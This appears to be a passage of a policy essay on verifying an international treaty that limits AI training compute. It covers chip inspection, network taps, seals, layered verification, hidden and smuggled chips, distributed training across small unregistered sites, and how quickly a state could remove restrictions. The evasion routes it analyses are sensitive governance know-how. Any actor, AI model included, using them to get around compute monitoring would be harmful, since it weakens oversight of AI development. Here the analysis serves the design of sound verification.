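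FlexHEGs and Cankaya's taps both aim to move the critical checks from a complicated AI chip to something simpler. But both governments have to trust a FlexHEG's guarantee processor, whereas in Cankaya's design each can use a processor that the other distrusts. The advantage of a guarantee processor is that it can count operations that produce no traffic outside the rack, including those used for training within a single rack, which taps can't detect.

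### Opening the chips

If the bound depends on the chip's design, the verifier has to compare real chips with that design. Inspectors would choose chips at random from working racks, remove their layers one at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design file. This destroys the chips, and it requires the manufacturer to disclose its design, which is among its most valuable secrets.

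A chip can match its design file and still contain an unwanted function if the function is in the file, so the comparison has a second stage. Engineers write a chip's logic in a hardware description language, and software turns that text into a physical layout. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against the original text as an open research problem.

The best measured detection rate comes from Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They made 40 small alterations to the design files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the real chips, and then looked for the differences in microscope images. They found 37, and all three misses involved the most modern chip, made with a 28-nanometre process. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of circuitry that make up a chip.

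AI chips are much harder to inspect. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, made with a 4-nanometre process. At the study's false alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 alarms, and analysts would have to explain each one. The study also used alterations that change the visible layout, so its detection rate does not cover changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon.

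The verifier would have to destroy a manageable number of chips. As with memory queries, a random sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance of exposing a state that altered 1 percent of its chips, if the examination detects every alteration. If it detected only half of the altered chips, the verifier would need 600. At an assumed 30,000 dollars each, those 600 would cost 18 million dollars, compared with 30 billion for a million chips. To rule out alterations in 0.1 percent of the chips, which could still supply 1.3e25 FLOP a year if they escaped every restriction, the verifier would have to destroy ten times as many.

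These figures assume that each additional chip inspected gives another chance to find an alteration. If the method can't detect a certain kind of alteration, it will miss it in all 600 chips. A larger sample raises the chance of finding a rare alteration only if the method can detect it. Otherwise, inspectors need a better microscope or a better comparison.

### Searching the racks, seals and cameras

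Undeclared links and memory are often easier to find than changes inside a chip, because they need physical parts. Inspectors can trace the cables, X-ray the circuit boards and compare each board with a reference that both sides have examined. Sensors can detect radio signals and any sounds that the servers shouldn't make. Cankaya would have these sensors send the verifier only an alarm, so that they don't become a means of spying.

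Inspectors have done similar work on missiles. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. A data centre is harder to inspect in one respect, because a chip or memory module fits in a pocket. Guards would have to control what staff carry in and out, as well as what leaves on trucks.

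An inspection shows only what was there on the day. Seals and cameras can then show whether anyone has opened a rack or moved a cable since. A good seal is hard to copy and can't be removed without visible damage. Cankaya thinks seals help but doubts that any could give full assurance against a highly capable state, now or perhaps ever. He would therefore keep the verifier's equipment under constant watch by cameras, sensors or vetted guards from varied backgrounds who also watch one another.

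He would also have inspectors visit unannounced and examine a random selection of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals. Parts that need destructive examination should be easy to swap, so that an inspector can take one to a laboratory at any time without interrupting service. The prover has the same right to check the verifier's sensors.

Repairs are a weak point because each time, someone has to open a rack and install new hardware. If 5 percent of a million chips needed replacing each year, that would be about 140 replacements a day. Inspectors could supervise that many, but they would have to add the replacement chips to the stock they sample from.

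### Why the layers have to be independent

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The first is security features in the chips, and the second is network taps, which they take to include FlexHEGs. The third uses outside sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing took place and compares that estimate with declared work that a trusted cluster has rerun. The other three, which rely on people, are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the verifier's own intelligence services.

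Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of having six layers. Suppose each layer would miss a particular violation half the time. If the misses were independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. But taps and outside sensors may rely on the same trusted cluster to rerun the work, and the three layers that depend on people all get weaker if very few people know about the violation. If taps and sensors always failed together, and the three people-based layers did too, the six layers would behave like three and miss one violation in eight.

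Layers based on people are valuable against a state that controls the hardware, because altering a chip does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. But these layers have a different weakness from technical ones, because some states could push the individual chance far below 1 percent by threatening staff or their families. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

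A whistleblower programme doesn't lower residual training compute either. It only makes it riskier for the prover to use the chips for training. The verifier should report these layers as a probability of detection next to the bound, not as a factor in calculating it.

Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people are the closest to ready, because these need little new technology. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on hardware security, network taps and the analysis of recorded work. An agreement signed before then would have to rely heavily on inspectors, informants and intelligence services to find out whether the equipment's reports were accurate.

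## Undeclared chips, reversal and the ageing of a bound

Inspectors can search only the buildings they know about, so the bound also depends on how many chips they never find. Published estimates of the share they would miss range from 0.1 to 5 percent, but much of that difference comes from measuring against different totals.

The AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80 percent interval, that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States finding clear evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both the diversion and the American effort to stop it are competent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses 5 percent of a government's own stock as an example of what it might hide, and doesn't derive the figure from data.

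ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. The AI Futures Project's interval comes to 20,000 to 280,000 chips, or 0.7 to 10 percent of China's stock. Five percent of China's stock is 140,000 chips, or 0.7 percent of the world's, which falls in the middle of that interval.

A bound on one country's training has to compare its hidden chips with its own declared ones. On that measure, even the optimistic end of the interval is seven times the 0.1 percent on which the thousandfold target is based, and hidden chips would contribute more than declared ones once the slowdown exceeded a factor of about 140. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so the hidden share of the chips inside China would be even higher.

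### What records and searches can find

In support of its caution, the essay cites a median error of 15 percent in intelligence agencies' past estimates of covert assets such as tanks and warheads. An error of that size on China's stock would be 420,000 chips, although it could be an overcount as easily as an undercount. According to the essay, chips should be easier to count than missiles, and two other sources give good reasons to agree. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the case for Plan A, estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten points out that the biggest sites use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that inspectors could find most of the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

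Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how well such records work when buyers want to avoid them. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because no one knows what fraction of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent. These chips escaped American export controls, but they might not escape a treaty, because China could declare them. Still, a government that wanted a hidden stock would find it easiest to start with chips that already have no paper trail.

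Records are most useful when someone compares them with a physical count. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI treats the diversion of the missing 50,000 as an unproven allegation and allows that none may have been diverted. Trade records alone show much less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments worth 13.4 million dollars, enough to buy about 500 H100s.

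Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Chips in military data centres are harder to track because a government may refuse to let a rival inspect the sites, and then it can't prove that it has no hidden chips even if it has none. Barnett also warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. One percent of that is 2 million, which could perform 2.5e28 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation.

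### The 16-chip threshold

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires owners to register any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if they work together on a job, or if the links between their machines have a combined speed of more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI chose that speed because it is slower than the links in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

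The draft prohibits training runs above 1e24 FLOP, which 16 H100s at 50 percent utilisation would reach in about four years and 64 in about one. Some readers of the draft find the 16-chip limit too strict because 16 chips would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5e26 FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs in their comparison. By the same reasoning, 64 chips would be safe for about 50 years even if training methods became ten times more efficient. But that estimate allows for only one tenfold improvement, and training methods have recently improved that much in about two years.

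The larger weakness is that an owner could divide one training run among many sites that are each too small to register. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for sites with ordinary 100-megabit internet connections and up to about two years to finish. The simulation reduces the chips' operations to account for losses from exchanging updates rarely, from compressing those updates, and from the sites' copies of the model drifting apart between exchanges. Drift usually causes the largest loss and can waste up to 85 percent of the computing. Dividing a model between sites adds a further loss.

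The table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each size of run. The last column shows what the same chips could do in one data centre over two years, at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed.

| Size of the run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Same chips in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6e24 FLOP |
| 1e25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 2.8e25 FLOP |
| 1e26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 3.8e27 FLOP |

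Two sites are enough to break the draft's limit because one site of 16 H100s could perform 8e23 FLOP alone in that time. The threshold therefore gives little protection against runs just above 1e24 FLOP, but it works much better against large ones. To reach 1e26 FLOP, the owner would need about 75,000 H100s and would get less than 3 percent of what they could do together. If a verifier could rule out any larger hidden site, a bound on single runs could count undeclared chips at much less than their full capacity. A bound on total training would not change, since every small site could train its own small model.

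The figure for 4,706 sites is also the least certain. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies and models up to 300 times as large. The simulation also assumes an unlimited supply of good training text. The results for two and 34 sites depend much less on extrapolation.

MIRI's memory limit for unregistered groups stops owners from using chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Rahman calculates that it cuts the largest model a site can hold from 240 billion weights to 91 billion, requires about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and raises the cost of a 1e25 run by about half. MIRI's earlier summary said the cost would nearly double. The limit equals the memory of 16 H100s, so it does nothing about the two-site run.

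Slower internet connections would raise the cost far more. At 10 megabits per second, Rahman's estimate for a 1e25 run rises from 31 million dollars to 2.8 billion. Rahman rejects a speed cap, though, because the verifier doesn't know where the sites are and would have to cap everyone's connection. Rahman instead recommends a chip registry with location checks, a memory limit and inspections at short notice, each rated "medium" against a state, and whistleblower programmes, rated "low". Most existing chips lack the features that location checks need, so older chips would remain a gap until they wear out.

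Ansari reports a more general objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. Ansari thinks large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Rahman's results support this concern for runs of 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP. Larger runs still involve many sites, technicians and purchases that investigators could find.

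### How quickly a government can undo the restrictions

A government can also leave the agreement openly. If it expels the inspectors and removes every restriction, a million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation can perform 3.5e25 FLOP a day. They pass the draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP in about 42 minutes and reach 1e26 in 2.9 days. In one day they perform more than the 2.5e25 FLOP that the same million chips, slowed a thousandfold, and 1,000 hidden chips at full speed could together perform in a year.

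Training a single model might take somewhat longer, because the training steps have to follow one another. A rough calculation by an AI model, in an appendix to the essay, suggests that training on 15 trillion tokens needs at least 250,000 steps. At two seconds per step, that takes about six days however many chips the owner has. The calculation extrapolates a hundredfold from experiments on small models, so the real minimum could be quite different, but it is unlikely to give other governments months to respond.

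How long the restrictions delay this depends on the work needed to remove them. The times below are rough judgements based on that work, not measurements.

| Restriction | What the owner has to do | Likely time | What the verifier might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit in network settings | Change the settings | Minutes | Nothing, unless it has its own meter |
| Chips switched off | Restore power and restart | Hours to days | Power use, seen from outside |
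| Limiters on each rack | Remove or replace them | Days | Cameras and taps going silent |
| Backend network removed | Reinstall cables and switches | Weeks, or months if the parts are gone | Large orders and building work |
| Chips without circuits for training | Replace the chips | Years | Chip orders and factory output |

The owner could train without undoing every restriction, because the frontend network alone is fast enough once the limiters are gone. The frontend equipment would therefore have to be slow too. The essay suggests replacing fast cables with connections that carry about 100 megabytes per second. But at that speed, the 27-gigabyte compressed update for a model with a trillion weights takes four and a half minutes to send, less than the five minutes a rack spends computing the next one, so low-communication training would hardly slow down. Equipment built to carry 10 megabytes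 per second would preserve a ninefold slowdown until the owner replaced it.

With time-limited licences, by contrast, the chips stop working unless an outside authority keeps renewing their permission to run. A government that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips when the licences expired, unless its engineers could defeat the lock. Rahman notes that current chips lack this mechanism and that most can't have it added later.

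How much warning the verifier gets also depends on how it monitors. With live cameras and taps, it knows within minutes that something has changed. If it inspects only every three months and keeps no equipment on site, the owner could perform up to 3.1e27 FLOP before the next visit. A bound meant to cover a breakdown of the agreement should therefore add the hardware's unrestricted capacity over the time the other parties would need to notice and respond, minus the time needed to remove the restrictions.

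Bringing the inspectors back would not undo the training. Barnett explains that nobody yet knows how to verify that an owner has deleted every copy of a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so a one-week lapse in inspections can leave the parties having to control inference permanently.

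### How a fixed limit ages

Even if no chips are hidden and every government stays in the agreement, a limit in FLOP gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit has to fall by a factor of g^t over t years to hold capability constant.

Estimates of g vary a great deal. Rahman uses 3 for current progress and assumes 1.5 under an agreement that restricts research. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Applied to the draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP, these give:

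| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after two years | Limit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4e23 FLOP | 1.3e23 FLOP |
| 3 times | 1.1e23 FLOP | 4.1e21 FLOP |
| 60 times | 2.8e20 FLOP | 1.3e15 FLOP |

The last figure is about one second of work for a single H100, so a rate of 60 is unlikely to last five years. Even in the middle row, the limit after two years is low enough for one unregistered group of 16 H100s to reach it in under seven months. After five years, a third of one H100's capacity would be enough to reach it in a year. Barnett thinks governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

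In the million-chip example, the bound becomes hard to maintain sooner. With a thousandfold slowdown, about half of the 2.5e25 FLOP a year comes from 1,000 hidden chips. To hold capability constant for two years with a threefold yearly gain, the verifier would have to raise the slowdown to 9,000 and reduce the hidden stock to about 110 chips. After five years, it would need a slowdown of 243,000 and no more than four hidden chips. Limiting the links between racks could not produce that slowdown, because each of the 13,900 racks can still train alone at full speed.

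The essay suggests that an owner could make progress on algorithms without any large runs, by training a model the size of GPT-3 on every rack of 100 chips every few hours. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, and such a rack would need about three months to repeat that run. But if methods have become 3 times more efficient each year, they are now about 700 times more efficient than in 2020, and the rack could match GPT-3's capability in about three hours.

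Restricting research slows this ageing, but it also makes longer training runs worthwhile. When methods, chips and budgets grow quickly, a run that starts later can overtake one that started much earlier. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI in which the longest worthwhile run, in years, is 1 divided by the sum of the continuous growth rates of these three factors. At current rates this is about four and a half months. With the slower progress Rahman expects under an agreement, it is about two years, so each hidden chip can contribute more than five times as much to a single run.

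Better methods can also reduce the slowdown factor, if they let racks train together with less traffic. The essay's guess is that finding ways around its strictest measures would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. That guess assumes that people do most of the research.

### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems doubled the speed of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. A limit would then have to fall by a factor of 81 over two years instead of 9, and by a factor of about 59,000 over five years instead of 243. An inference-only rule doesn't prevent this, because a model can do research without being trained further. Barnett warns that such models could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone, and would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

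Better algorithms also reach hidden projects more easily than chips do, because they can spread as ideas or code. This is one reason Plan A restricts algorithmic progress heavily but lets the stock of declared chips grow. A larger declared stock leaves a hidden project further behind, but it also increases what a government could do if it left the agreement.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all. Barnett rates progress in algorithms and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and untracked chips and distributed training as difficult to reverse. In Barnett's view, governments could still recover from a successful attack on their monitoring equipment or a refusal to accept inspections. These ratings are judgements, without probabilities or dates. Barnett expects no clear sign before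 a point of no return, so wants governments to act now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing monitoring equipment.

The essay argues that a bound lasting only a year or two could still be worth negotiating, because "a year could be enough". If governments need a year to install the first measures, and those measures then hold for another year, engineers have two years to develop stronger security features in the chips themselves. That may be long enough to produce a working design, but probably not to get it into enough chips, since the estimate Ansari cites for secure metering allows four years just for the new chips to spread.

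Governments could also use the delay to test existing models or negotiate a stricter agreement. They would have less time for this if they signed when AI systems were already doing much of the research.
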